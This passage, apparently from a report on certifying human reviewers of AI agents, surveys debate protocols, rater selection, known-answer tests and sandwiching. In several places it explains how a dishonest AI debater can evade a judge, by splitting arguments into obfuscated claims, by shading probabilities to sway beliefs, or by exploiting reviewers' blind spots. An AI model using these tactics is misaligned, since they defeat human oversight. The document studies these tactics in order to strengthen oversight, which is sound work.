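Some debates fail however good the judge is. A debater can split an argument into claims so that one is false but neither side can find out which. For example, a quick test can show that a large product of two primes isn't prime, but a dishonest debater can divide the possible factors into a thousand ranges and claim, for each range, that it contains no factor. The opponent knows that one of these claims is false but can't tell which, and so can't show the judge the error. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

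Prover-estimator debate, the protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, is designed so that the opponent no longer has to find the flaw in an argument, only to estimate how probable each part is. The first debater then has to identify a wrong estimate and say whether it is too high or too low. The protocol accepts only stable arguments, whose conclusions don't change much when the probabilities of their parts change slightly. It rejects even a true claim if the first debater has no stable argument for it, which makes the protocol less useful but not less safe. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in how an earlier preprint defined stability.

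The human judge decides the last round, which carries the largest reward. If each round multiplies the reward by four, three levels of splitting make the last round worth 64 times as much as the first. The proof relies on this increase so that an honest debater can recover earlier losses once the human answers. If the human answers wrongly, the largest reward therefore goes to the wrong debater.

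*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) simplifies the protocol and strengthens the guarantee, which now holds for each question and not just on average. In the paper's example, Alice says that most published papers support a modelling assumption, and she labels two thirds of them as supporting it. If most papers do not support it, at least a quarter of her "supporting" labels are false, so Bob has at least a one in four chance of finding a false label by picking one of those papers at random. If Alice had labelled only 50 of 99 papers as supporting, a single false label could overturn her claim, and Bob could win by showing that her argument is too sensitive.

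The sensitivity of an argument, ρ, is 4 in the two-thirds case. After d rounds of splitting, a human judges the one remaining claim, and a lying Alice loses with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. With ρ = 4 and three rounds, that is one in 64. At that rate, catching her with 99% probability would take 293 debates, each with one human judgement, compared with 970,299 judgements to check every final claim if each claim splits into 99.

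Li and colleagues assume an oracle that doesn't err. Suppose instead that the judge wrongly rejects 1% of true final claims, at random. If one loss is enough to reject Alice, an honest Alice wins all 293 runs only about 5% of the time. For her to have a 90% chance of winning them all, the judge could reject no more than about one true claim in 2,800. Counting her losses over many runs would tolerate more errors than rejecting her at the first loss, but the judge's false-rejection rate would still have to stay well below one in 64, or an honest Alice might lose as often as a lying one.

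Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it can use human judgement only by asking questions and receiving answers. With ρ = 4 at every split and three rounds, a checker that is right 90% of the time needs at least 52 human answers, even with an honest Bob helping. Doing much better requires a further assumption about human judgements.

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, show that under certain assumptions a verifier can check a single AI model's work without an opposing model. If the oracle, which stands for human judgement, gives answers that follow a sufficiently simple algebraic formula, the verifier needs to ask it only one question. Nobody has shown that human judgement has that structure. Their other assumption, which is closer to practice, is that the computation is robust, meaning that its output stays the same when a small fraction of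 the oracle's answers change. The verifier then only has to spot-check some of the answers. The paper suggests making tasks robust by rephrasing questions or taking a majority vote.

People's mistakes and the model's lies would both count toward a task's error allowance. If the task tolerates 5% wrong answers and people get 4% wrong, only 1% is left for lies, and the verifier needs roughly five times as many spot checks as it would if people made no mistakes. A majority vote reduces human error only if the voters don't share the same misconception.

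### Correct verdicts that still mislead

In the failures discussed so far, the judge reaches the wrong verdict. Holland and colleagues consider debates in which the judge reaches the right verdict, but the debater also influences what else the judge believes. In their example, a debater proves that a bridge is unsafe, but does so by choosing evidence that also suggests neglected maintenance was to blame. The judge may come away with a view on the cause, even though the debate never required a decision about it.

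Their theorems are narrower than this example. They concern how much information about a side question a debate transcript carries, not what a judge comes to believe. A debater who slightly shades each reported probability can keep almost the same chance of winning while the transcript reveals more and more about the side question. In the least demanding case, the shading must stay below about 0.04 percentage points, so the proof guarantees a large leak only for debates with roughly millions of steps. Holland and colleagues also show that letting the opponent challenge a persistent lean across many steps limits this strategy, but it gives the verifier more work. Experiments are needed to determine how far selective framing sways real judges.

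### What a debate certificate would have to measure

A score for picking the right winner in ordinary debates would leave out most of what these results depend on. A certificate for a debate judge would have to cover:

- False acceptance and false rejection of final claims, measured separately. As the repeated debates show, a false-rejection rate of 1% can ruin a protocol that looks very efficient on paper.
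- Accuracy on the questions that trained debaters bring to the judge, including debaters trained to win with false claims.
- The error rate for each kind of question, not just the average.
- Whether the verdict changes with the length, wording or order of the arguments when the facts stay the same. A debater can exploit any such dependence.
- The ability to recognise a bad split. Li and colleagues require that people can easily verify how the parts of an argument support the whole. Buhl and colleagues warn that a debater might define the same term differently in different parts, which a judge who sees only the last part can't notice.
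- What the judge believes afterwards about related questions that the debate did not settle, if those beliefs could affect later decisions.

If several people supply the judgements, the examiner also has to test them on the same questions to find the errors they share, because those are the ones training will reinforce.

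## Choosing candidates by credentials, experience and entry tests

Testing whether one person meets the company's pass mark of 0.974 requires many prepared cases and hours of the candidate's time, so the company screens applicants first. It can check a degree or licence, which takes minutes, or confirm how much relevant work someone has done, which takes a little longer. It can also give a short test on samples of the real work, which takes the most work to set up because someone has to write items with known answers and keep them secret.

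### How AI developers choose raters

OpenAI used an entry test to choose about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, a 2022 model trained on human ratings. Candidates ranked model answers and flagged sensitive text, and OpenAI favoured those whose labels matched its researchers'. The test therefore couldn't catch mistakes that candidates shared with the researchers. OpenAI also hired a second group without the test, and its members agreed with one another on 77% of comparisons, compared with 73% in the screened group. Agreement doesn't measure accuracy, but the figures don't suggest that the test selected more consistent raters.

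GPQA, a 2023 set of graduate-level science questions, shows how much a credential can matter. People who had a PhD in the relevant field, or were studying for one, answered 65% correctly. Skilled people from other fields answered 34% correctly, despite spending over half an hour on each question with free use of the web. Random guessing would give 25%. Even the experts got about a third wrong, though they later recognised some of these errors as slips.

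Many recent projects recruit working professionals. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), which tested AI models on tasks from 44 occupations, required experts to have at least four years' experience and to pass a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz. Expert graders still agreed with each other only 71% of the time. *ProfBench* (2025) generally asked its consultants to have two years' experience at one of seven named firms, or four years elsewhere, and then interviewed them.

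In medicine, *ProMedical* (2026) used ten licensed physicians with at least five years of practice to judge model answers. *PhysicianBench* (2026) recruited 11 clinicians through Stanford's networks to check test material, and *LiveClin* (2026) used 239 physicians for the same purpose. These details don't show how often the doctors judge correctly.

Some projects also test candidates on a sample of the work. *Xpertbench* (2026) required three years' practice, an exam in the candidate's field and a trial task with the same instructions as the real one. A senior colleague could reject the trial work. *AgenticVBench* (2026), which tests AI agents on video editing, screened about 50 professionals and accepted 20 to write its marking criteria. An acceptance rate of about 40% shows that the project was selective, but to know whether it chose the right 20, we would need to know how well both the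 accepted and the rejected candidates did the work.

### What a credential predicts

A credential shows that someone once met a standard set by a university, employer or professional body. That standard rarely covers the checks in an oversight protocol, and the holder's skills may have declined since. Candidates can also exaggerate their experience on a CV, or pass the work to someone else once hired.

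In *Expert Status and Performance*, Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011) asked 123 specialists in fields such as ecology and public health to predict how well they and their colleagues would answer factual questions about their own field. People with more years of experience tended to be rated higher, and participants largely agreed about who would do well, even when they had heard only a one-minute introduction from each person. But the ratings predicted accuracy poorly. Higher-rated people gave somewhat better first answers in four of the six workshops and somewhat worse ones in the other two, and none of the correlations was statistically significant. Each person answered only five to ten questions, so the study could easily have missed a modest link between ratings and accuracy, though a strong one looks unlikely.

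Later studies have mostly found the same. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* found no clear difference in accuracy by title, age or type of employer among 76 people estimating quantities about the Great Barrier Reef. In *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*, participants judged whether published findings would hold up when repeated. Their accuracy was related to their knowledge of statistics, but not to their education, publications or experience. An exception is *Diagnostic accuracy differences in detecting wound maceration between humans and artificial intelligence*, in which a relevant formal qualification predicted more accurate wound assessments, though work experience did not. A qualification may be more useful when it covers the specific judgement the job requires.

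Choosing among people who all hold the same credential may achieve little. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 judgements that 186 physicians made of AI health answers. Differences in the physicians' overall leniency explained only 2.4% of the variation in their verdicts. Removing the votes of seven outlying physicians lowered the disagreement rate of 22.5% by just 0.06 percentage points. The study had no correct answers to compare the verdicts with, so physicians could still differ in accuracy. But about 82% of the variation was specific to the case or to how a particular physician responded to it, which suggests that someone's verdicts on a few cases would reveal little about how they will judge the next one.

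### How much practice mammogram readers need

Experience should help most where people find out whether they were right. Burgman and colleagues give the example of weather forecasters, who learn within days whether a forecast was correct. The company's reviewer may never learn that an accepted report was false, so ten years in the job might teach them little about their own mistakes.

Breast screening is a good setting for testing whether experience is a useful criterion for choosing overseers, because regulators require a minimum volume of practice and researchers can compare volume with measured accuracy. A reader examines each mammogram and decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. Missing a cancer is like accepting a false report, and recalling a healthy woman is like rejecting a true one.

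The US rules in eCFR's *Quality standards* require a physician to have a medical licence, either specialist certification or three months' training, and normally 240 supervised readings before reading mammograms alone. The physician must then read 960 every two years, but the personnel rules don't specify how many of those readings must be correct. When the Food and Drug Administration proposed minimum training and experience requirements in the Federal Register (1996), it acknowledged that there was no continuing competency test for reading mammograms.

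England requires its screening mammogram readers to read 5,000 cases a year, a figure that came from expert opinion, according to *Optimum screening mammography reading volumes* (2021). The study examined the records of 759 English readers and found that 42% fell short of the requirement. Readers with 2,000 cases a year recalled 5.8% of women for further tests, while those with 10,000 recalled 4.5%. Both groups found about 7.6 cancers per 1,000 women, so the readers with more cases raised fewer false alarms without finding more cancers. Practice may not be the cause, since the programme may give more work to readers who already raise fewer false alarms. The records also leave out cancers that both of a woman's readers missed.

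Test sets with known answers avoid that last problem. *A machine learning model based on readers' characteristics to predict their performances* (Gandomkar, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) studied 905 readers, who each examined at least one set of 60 cases, 20 of them cancers. The table shows their average results, with standard deviations in brackets to show how widely individual readers varied.

| Mammograms read per week | Readers | Cancers caught | Healthy cases cleared |
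|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 63% (25) | 69% (33) |
| Under 20 | 261 | 76% (17) | 71% (19) |
| 20–50 | 72 | 84% (13) | 71% (18) |
| 51–100 | 113 | 82% (16) | 77% (14) |
| 101–150 | 122 | 85% (12) | 77% (15) |
| 151–200 | 167 | 85% (11) | 77% (15) |
| Over 200 | 157 | 86% (12) | 78% (15) |

The catch rate rises with volume up to about 20 cases a week, or 1,000 a year, and then hardly changes. Most readers in the English study were above that level, which may be why it found no effect on cancer detection. Very high volumes may do harm. *A survey by the European Society of Breast Imaging on radiologists' preferences* cites Norwegian data in which readers tended to miss more cancers once they passed 10,000 readings a year.

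The variation within each row matters more for choosing an individual. Some of it arises because the nine test sets differed in difficulty, but readers also vary widely on identical cases. In *Association between Radiologists' Experience and Accuracy in Interpreting Screening Mammograms*, 28 radiologists read the same 200 mammograms. Routine mammogram readers caught 85% of cancers on average and the others caught 84%, with individual rates ranging from 63% to 97% in both groups. But routine readers cleared more of the healthy cases, 66% against 56%.

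Gandomkar and colleagues also measured how well reading volume and the difficulty of the test set together predict which readers are in the better half. Given one reader from each half, these two factors identify the better one about 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Adding details such as years of experience and specialist training raises that to 78%. Such predictions could help a screening programme decide whom to check first, but they would often be wrong about individuals.

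Candidates can also easily meet a required number of reviews without becoming more competent. An engineer who approved 1,000 reports at a glance has the same count as one who checked each report against the logs.

Performance on a test set is a better guide to missed cancers than reading volume. *Relationship Between Mammography Readers Real-life Performance and Performance in a Test set* (Chen, James and colleagues, 2020) found that readers with unusually poor results on PERFORMS, a British test scheme, detected 7.2 cancers per 1,000 women in their everyday work, compared with 7.9 for other readers. The difference is modest, but the English study found no effect of volume on cancer detection.

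### What a short entry test adds

An entry test measures performance on the work itself. *QuALITY* (2021), a reading-comprehension benchmark, screened online workers with ten questions, two of them deliberately ambiguous. To pass, workers had to answer all but one of the clear questions correctly and spot at least one of the ambiguous ones. They also had to recognise at least half of the clear questions as clear, so they could not pass by calling every question ambiguous. The company could include a few reports whose evidence does not support a conclusion either way.

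The closest evidence to the company's case comes from *Exploring Microtask Crowdsourcing as a Means of Fault Localization* (2016), in which online workers took a qualification test and then looked for known faults in program code. Workers with higher test scores gave more correct answers, but the correlation was weak (Kendall's tau of 0.13). Ignoring ties, the worker with the higher score was also the more accurate in about 57% of pairs. Test scores still separated good workers from poor ones better than profession did.

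*Exploring Effectiveness of Inter-Microtask Qualification Tests in Crowdsourcing* (2020) found that workers who had passed an entry test labelled more accurately than workers with no qualification, even when the test used a different task from the job. Workers with the platform's "Masters" credential were the least accurate group on the harder task. This is a reason to be cautious about projects such as *VisJudge-Bench* (2025), which required raters to have an approval rating of at least 97% on a crowdsourcing platform. People can earn such a rating on easy tasks, or from clients who approve work without checking it.

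Other results are mixed. Short objective tests in *Knowing Your Annotator* (2023) predicted with 80% accuracy whether people would rate emotional content reliably, but the study had only 20 participants. The entry quiz in the replicability study did not convincingly predict accuracy. These studies may underestimate the value of entry tests, because people who fail usually don't go on to do the work, which leaves the weakest candidates out of the comparison.

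People who pass an entry test still vary in how well they do the work. In *Microtask crowdsourcing for disease mention annotation in PubMed abstracts* (2014), 346 people took an entry test, and the 145 who passed went on to mark the names of diseases in medical abstracts. Their average score was 0.76 out of 1, with a standard deviation of 0.13. Some of that variation was luck, since many marked only a few abstracts. The project later blocked one worker who had passed the entry test but kept performing poorly on hidden questions with known answers.

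### When an AI takes the test

The best AI models now score higher on GPQA than its expert validators did. A candidate who takes a written test at home can therefore submit expert-level answers without understanding the questions. Candidates can also cheat on trial tasks by asking a model whether a report is sound and copying its answer.

A candidate who uses an AI model to pass the entry test may know too little for the job, and may also keep using the model once hired. A second AI model would then be reviewing the first one's work, and the two may make the same mistakes. The protocol's guarantee would depend on the second model's reliability as a reviewer, which nobody has measured.

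The company can have candidates take the test under supervision, with only the tools the protocol allows, including any AI assistant that reviewers use on the job. It can also record which logs a candidate opens and ask them afterwards to explain a verdict. Using new items for each sitting prevents candidates from passing on the answers to later ones.

### Finding good judges or training them

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* asks whether developers can find people who are already good at judging debates or have to train them. It compares such judges to "superforecasters", amateurs who predicted world events better than many professionals and kept doing so for years. Researchers identified them by their record of correct predictions. Practice made them better still, and even brief training improved ordinary forecasters for a year or more. Developers might be able to find or train "superjudges"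 in the same way.

A developer might filter candidates by comparing their verdicts with those of other judges, people with more time, or experts. Researchers would still need questions with known answers to test whether such a filter works. The paper also suggests that debate may correct the errors of judges above a certain ability and amplify the errors of those below it. If there is such a threshold, a small improvement in a judge near it would matter a great deal. The paper presents this as an intuition, and the threshold could differ between questions.

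Research on other kinds of judgement suggests that work samples are a better basis for selection than reputation. The evidence for training is harder to interpret. *Test-set results can predict participants' development in breast-screen cancer detection* followed 41 mammogram readers before and after they worked through test sets. The median detection rate rose from 55 to 62 cancers per 10,000 cases, a change that chance could plausibly explain. Rates rose for 28 readers and fell for 13. But the readers who improved had started at a median of 53 and those who declined at 62, and each group ended near where the other began. Ordinary year-to-year fluctuation in detection rates would produce the same pattern.

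Changing the procedure may also help. In all six of Burgman and colleagues' workshops, average accuracy improved after participants saw one another's estimates and, in most workshops, discussed the differences. The group's average was then usually at least as accurate as its most highly regarded member had been before the discussion.

*Methodological reflections for AI alignment research using human feedback* (Hagendorff and Fabi, 2023) proposes both selecting and training people who rate AI-written summaries. After a screening test, candidates would rate deliberately tricky examples and get feedback on each. They could start work only after rating at least ten of them within one point of an expert's rating on a six-point scale. The company could train its reviewers in a similar way, but it should use new material for the certification test so that candidates can't pass by remembering the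 feedback.

### Which screens may exclude a candidate

The company can reasonably turn people away for lacking a credential if the law requires the credential, or if the checks depend on knowledge that the company's own training can't supply. Otherwise it would lose capable people for little gain in accuracy. Requiring some prior practice makes sense if the minimum is low, since the mammogram results suggest that the least practised readers miss the most. A failed entry test is the strongest reason to turn someone away, because the test samples the job itself.

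None of these screens can certify anyone. Credentials and experience show which groups tend to do better, but they don't give a value of c for a particular person. An entry test measures the person but is too short to certify them. Suppose 100 people apply, ten with an execution reliability of 0.98 and 90 with a reliability of 0.90. The company gives each candidate ten checks and allows no mistakes. About eight of the ten strong candidates pass, and so do about 31 of the 90 weaker ones. If the company allowed three attempts, each with new items, a weaker candidate would have a 72% chance of passing at least once.

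If candidates get only one attempt, the entry test saves the company about 60 full examinations and raises the share of strong candidates from one in ten to one in five. The other four in five who pass the entry test are still below the pass mark for the full examination, and their entry scores are as perfect as those of the strong candidates.

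## Building a test whose answers are known

To find the strong candidates among those who pass the entry test, the company needs a longer test made of known-answer items, which are cases where the examiner knows the correct answer and the candidate doesn't.

Each item should be a single check, because the pass mark of 0.974 applies to single checks and combining four checks can hide many mistakes. A reviewer with an execution reliability of only 0.70 would still reject at least 96% of false reports, so a test that scored final verdicts would overstate their competence. The correct answer to an item is the result a correctly executed check would give. This can differ from the truth about the report, because a correctly executed check may pass a false report up to a fifth of the time.

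### Where the answers come from

An examiner can establish the right answer by running something, by asking experts or by planting the error. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) uses all three methods. It contains five sets of long solutions to hard problems, some sound and some flawed, with experts' notes on most of the flaws. One set covers medical exam questions, another covers theorems in mathematics and science, a third extends the GPQA science questions, and a fourth covers programming. The fifth combines surgery, law and Lojban, an invented language with a strict grammar.

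For the programming set, GPT-4 put subtle bugs into working programs. Recchia and colleagues ran each altered program on the problem's test cases and kept only those that failed. Failing a test case proves that a program is wrong, but a program can pass them all and still contain a bug, so two programmers also reviewed each one. To reject a program, they had to give an input on which it failed. A computer science lecturer decided the 32 cases in which they disagreed with each other or with the answer key.

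A mechanical check also depends on someone's definition of correctness. A parser confirmed which Lojban sentences were grammatical, but one of the two expert reviewers objected to 18 of the 48 questions because Lojban speakers disagree about some of the rules.

The company can run its own mechanical check. Engineers slow down a copy of the software with a deliberate change, ask the agent to investigate, and undo the change to confirm that it was the cause.

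Expert panels can judge answers that can't be checked by running something, but their verdicts are less certain. For the medical set, two clinicians judged GPT-4's answer to each exam question without seeing the official key. They could use the internet freely and spent a median of 29 minutes per question. For 97 of the 319 questions, neither clinician chose the official answer. The clinicians may have been wrong, the key may have been wrong, or British and American practice may differ. Recchia and colleagues left those 97 questions out of their results.

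Selecting for hard questions may have made this worse. GPT-4 got 80% of the questions in the set wrong according to the key, but a good model also appears to be wrong whenever the key is mistaken. If 2% of a key's answers were wrong and the model were right 90% of the time, about one in six of the questions on which the model and the key disagree would have a wrong answer in the key.

A panel also shouldn't include the person being tested. In *Assessing the performance of artificial intelligence in detecting electrographic status epilepticus*, a majority vote of seven readers decided which brain recordings showed a prolonged seizure. One reader caught 75% of the seizures when their vote counted towards the majority and 60% when it didn't. Leaving out one reader's vote could cut the number of recognised seizures from eight to three.

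An examiner who plants an error in sound work knows what is wrong and where. For the theorem set, GPT-4 introduced an error into each solution and reported which step it had changed. Recchia and colleagues reviewed the results by hand and kept 95 of the 187 solutions. They rejected the rest because the original already contained a mistake, the original was too brief to verify, or GPT-4 had failed to introduce a reasonable error. Four of the 95 corrupted solutions still reached the right answer.

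Planted errors may also differ from real ones. *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model* used 127 planted errors modelled on common patterns, and found 117 real errors in 800 ordinary reports. According to the study, the planted errors can't capture the full variety of real ones. The most common real error was an omission, which an examiner who only alters existing statements would never produce.

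Planting flaws can also leave traces. In the programming set, people wrote the correct programs and GPT-4 altered the flawed ones, so a candidate could learn to recognise GPT-4's style instead of the bugs. In the science set, GPT-4 drafted both versions, which removes that clue.

With a pass mark as high as 0.974, even a few errors in the answer key matter. If 3% of the key's answers are wrong, a perfect reviewer scores 0.97 and fails. If 1% are wrong, a reviewer needs a true reliability of 0.984 to score 0.974 on average. Candidates who share a misconception with the person who wrote the key gain marks from it.

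### What experts caught

Recchia and colleagues compared human experts with the answer keys. The table shows single experts, except for surgery, where three clinicians voted.

| Material | Flawed items caught | Sound items accepted | Flaws described as in the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs | 98% | 99% | Not measured |
| Arguments about programs | 92% | 93% | 60% |
| Sentences about surgery | 90% | 92% | 85% |
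| Sentences about Lojban | 87% | 99% | 87% |
| Sentences about law | 82% | 96% | 59% |
| Answers to medical exam questions | 44% | 92% | 34% |

Experts recognised 92% of the flawed arguments about programs but described the flaw listed in the answer key for only 60%. The second figure was 26% for arguments that reached the right conclusion through faulty reasoning. Part of the gap may be due to ambiguity, since experts can name different genuine flaws in the same argument, and an AI model decided whether the descriptions matched. But someone who marks a check as failed because of a flaw that doesn't exist has not carried it out correctly. The company should ask candidates to name the flaw and accept any genuine one, even if it is missing from the key.

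The results for surgery, law and Lojban exclude the roughly 18% of sentences on which the original reviewers disagreed. Excluding disputed items makes the answer key more trustworthy, but it also makes the test easier than actual oversight, because the agent will still produce disputed cases.

### Making the items

For the company, the procedure could run as follows:

1. Engineers sample real reports and note which records they rely on, how long the evidence is and which checks reviewers perform. They add the errors behind any false reports that the company has acted on.
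2. They establish the right result of each check by a route that doesn't depend on the agent or the candidate, rerunning the original measurement where possible.
3. To make a flawed item, they change one thing in a sound one. The agent then rewrites the surrounding argument to fit, and rewrites the sound items too, so that style gives nothing away.
4. Two specialists who haven't seen the key work through each item without a time limit. Engineers repair or drop any item on which a specialist disagrees with the key, and record how many they drop.
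5. Experienced reviewers try the items under working conditions. If the strongest reviewers keep failing an item, the engineers check its key again.
6. The examiner keeps the key secret and replaces items that may have leaked.

In the third step, a person usually has to make the flaw subtle enough. Recchia and colleagues asked science experts for errors that could fool a non-expert who had time to search the web, and the experts changed 165 of the 198 flawed solutions that GPT-4 had drafted.

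The test should use the job's tools and time limits, and its sessions should last as long as a normal shift so that it also measures how candidates perform when tired. Some evidence should be accurate but far too long. The errors should range from obvious ones to the subtlest the agent could plausibly produce, with extra items at the hard end, where reviewers are likely to be least reliable.

The test should score flawed and sound items separately. *A guide to measuring expert performance in forensic pattern matching* gives the example of a test in which 90% of fingerprint pairs come from the same finger. Someone who knows nothing about fingerprints and always answers "same" gets 90% right, and may outscore a competent but cautious examiner.

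### When errors are rare

Making half the items flawed keeps the test short. It takes 100 reports to include 50 false ones, whereas at the company's real rate of 5% it would take 1,000. But people miss more targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the first experiment on it, in which cutting the share of images with a target from 50% to 1% raised the miss rate from 7% to 30%.

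Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. The rarity of targets had no reliable effect on people's ability to tell them from non-targets, but it made people want more evidence before reporting one, so they missed more targets and usually raised fewer false alarms. This shift was larger when people heard after every decision whether they had been right. Professionals were not clearly less affected than novices. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so the average shift may be exaggerated.

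The effect also appears in tasks closer to the reviewer's. Growns, Dunn and colleagues (2022), in *The low prevalence effect in fingerprint comparison amongst forensic science trainees*, asked students and untrained people to compare pairs of fingerprints. Participants wrongly called 45% of the pairs from different people matches when such pairs made up half the test, and 70% when they made up only a tenth. The students were as susceptible as the untrained people.

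Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a separate session. Radiologists missed a much higher share of the cancers in normal work than in the separate session. The session presumably differed from normal work in other ways too, so the rarity of cancer may not explain the whole difference.

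At the company, only about 1.3% of the reviewer's checks should fail, well below the 5% figure. This is because a true report goes through four checks that should all pass, while a false one usually ends at its first failure. Suppose a reviewer wrongly passes 7% of failing checks in a test where half the items are flawed, but 30% at work, as in the first experiment. The bound on accepting a false report then rises from 0.4% to 3.7%, so a reviewer who seemed well within the 1% target would not meet it. Those miss rates come from people searching pictures and may not apply to logs, but they show how much the share of flawed items could matter.

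Feedback at work could add to the problem, because a reviewer who hears about their false alarms but never about the false reports they accepted has a reason to become more lenient.

Researchers disagree about the cause. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes most misses to drifting attention, based on an experiment with 60 people. If that is right, shorter sessions might help. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes the effect as stubborn, so the company shouldn't assume that a warning or some training will remove it.

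A test in which half the items contain flaws can still show which errors a reviewer is able to recognise, but the company should treat the catch rate as a best case. It can add a long block of items in which flaws are about as rare as they are at work, give no feedback, and measure how far the catch rate falls. Planting errors in live work after certification gives a more realistic measure.

Candidates shouldn't know what share of the test's answers are correct. Partway through the medical set, Recchia and colleagues told the clinicians that GPT-4 had got only 20% of the questions right. The clinician who reviewed every question then agreed with the model 58% of the time, down from 69%, and with the answer key 58% of the time, up from 46%. The agreement rates of the other clinicians, who had shared the second review, didn't change.

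### Why a high average can mislead

Suppose the test contains 80 flawed items, and ten of them depend on measurements taken just after a restart. A reviewer catches all 70 of the others and six of the ten restart errors. The overall score is 76 out of 80, or 95%, but the score on restart errors is 60%. If 40 of the 80 items had been restart errors, the same reviewer would have scored 80% overall by catching the same share of each type. The overall score therefore depends on the examiner's choice of items as well as on the reviewer.

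If an agent makes mostly restart errors, the reviewer's reliability is effectively 0.60, whatever the certificate states. A false report would get through four checks at most 0.3% of the time with a reliability of 0.95, but that bound rises to 7.3% with 0.60. Since the guarantee covers every possible reply, the company has to use 0.60 even if restart errors are rare today.

Real errors cluster like this. In *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology*, pathologists with an AI assistant missed 35 of 312 cancers. The assistant was also wrong in 19 of these misses, and these 19 all came from six cases, with features such as damaged slides or a normal-looking surface above the tumour.

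The company should therefore score each type of error separately and use the lowest score in the guarantee. Ten items are too few to measure any one type well, so this makes the test longer. If the score for one type falls below the pass mark, the company can train the reviewer on that type and retest them with new items. It could also send reports that rely on restart measurements to someone else and exclude those reports from the certificate.

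Separate scores can't reveal a weakness on a type of error that nobody put in the test. To roughly estimate how many types are missing, the company can ask two teams to list types independently. If each lists 20 and ten appear on both lists, the standard estimate is 20 × 20 ÷ 10, or 40 types in all. The two lists cover 30 of them, which leaves ten that neither team thought of. The true number is probably higher, because the estimate assumes every type is equally easy to think of.

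The company can also have a second AI system search for false evidence that experienced reviewers accept. Recchia and colleagues suggest adversarial training for future test sets, since a deceptive model may make different errors from the ones they collected. This search can uncover new types of false evidence but can't rule out others.

### How fingerprint examiners scored

The best-known tests of working professionals on known-answer material come from forensic science. *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2011) reports a black-box study, which records what examiners decide but not how. The study tested 169 practising examiners with a median of ten years' experience. Each had several weeks to compare about 100 pairs of prints, drawn from a pool of 744. One print in each pair was like those found at crime scenes and the other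 was a clean reference print. The researchers had collected the test prints themselves, so they knew which pairs came from the same finger. To find difficult pairs from different fingers, they searched a database covering more than 58 million people.

Examiners wrongly declared a match in six of 4,083 comparisons of prints from different fingers, or 0.1%. They wrongly ruled out a match in 7.5% of comparisons of prints from the same finger, and 85% of examiners made that mistake at least once.

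Even these errors were concentrated in certain prints. Five crime-scene prints accounted for all six false matches, and four of the five came from galvanised metal dusted with grey powder, although only 18% of the crime-scene prints in the different-finger pairs did. If missed matches fell at random, two examiners would both miss the same one about 0.3% of the time. Ulery and colleagues estimated the actual rate at 0.85%, which is higher because some pairs misled many examiners.

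Examiners could also answer "inconclusive" or decline to use a print, which makes error rates harder to interpret. One examiner never wrongly ruled out a match, but identified only 16% of same-finger pairs and ruled out only 5% of different-finger pairs. The company's protocol has no such option. If a candidate can't decide, the test should count the check as failed, as it would be at work.

The study measured examiners as a group. Each examiner saw only about 33 different-finger pairs, far too few to estimate one person's rate of false matches. A follow-up, *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches* (2025), gave each of 156 examiners 80 different-finger pairs and 20 same-finger pairs. They declared false matches in 0.2% of responses to the different-finger pairs, and one examiner made most of those errors. The group rate therefore understates that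 examiner's error rate and overstates the rate for the others.

People do not always repeat their own decisions either. Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012), in *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, retested 72 examiners after about seven months and found that they repeated roughly 90% of their decisions. Most of the changed decisions became inconclusive.

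Critics doubt that these tests are realistic. Quigley-McBride and Blackall (2025), in *On the Continuum of Foundational Validity*, point out that participants knew researchers were checking their answers, which may have made them more cautious about declaring a match. They add that test prints tend to be cleaner than those from crime scenes, that the mix of pairs may not match casework, and that one research group produced much of the evidence. In the 2011 study, most participants who answered a survey considered the prints representative. But other studies with different materials have reported error rates of 15.9% and 18.1%, so the choice of items matters.

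Their main objection is that examiners have no standard method, so the results don't show how well any particular procedure works. The company's protocol prescribes a procedure, but the examiner still has to confirm that candidates follow it during the test.

A laboratory in Houston avoided some of these problems by disguising test prints as real cases. CSAFE's *Latent Print Quality in Blind Proficiency Testing* (2021) describes the results for 376 prints in 144 cases over two years. Examiners declared no false matches, but for 41% of the prints they found no match even though the right person was in the database. For all but two of those prints, the database search had failed to return the right person as a candidate. A test that gave examiners both prints would not have revealed this problem. If the company's reviewers have to find the original records before they can compare anything,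 the test has to include that search.

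## Testing people who cannot check the work unaided

The tests described so far suit reviewers who know enough to carry out each check. Suppose the company's agent starts investigating faults in the storage engine, a part of the software that only three engineers understand, and those engineers have no time to review its reports. The reviewer can't judge the evidence alone but can ask an AI model to explain it. The company needs to know how reliable the reviewer is with that help. Researchers study such questions with an experiment called sandwiching.

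### How a sandwiching experiment works

In a sandwiching experiment, a model sits between two groups of people. It knows more about the task than one group and less than the other. Ajeya Cotra proposed the idea in 2021, and Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, developed it into a research design with three roles:

- **Non-experts** understand the task and try in good faith to get it done, but lack some of the knowledge or skill it needs.
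- **The model** has most of that knowledge but doesn't use it reliably.
- **Experts** know enough to supervise the model themselves. They stay out of the work until the end, when they grade the result.

In Cotra's example, people with no medical training try to get sound medical advice from a model trained on good research along with a lot of bad research. They can't ask a clinician or look anything up. They might accept only advice that the model gives consistently and supports with reasonable-sounding evidence. Clinicians then grade the advice.

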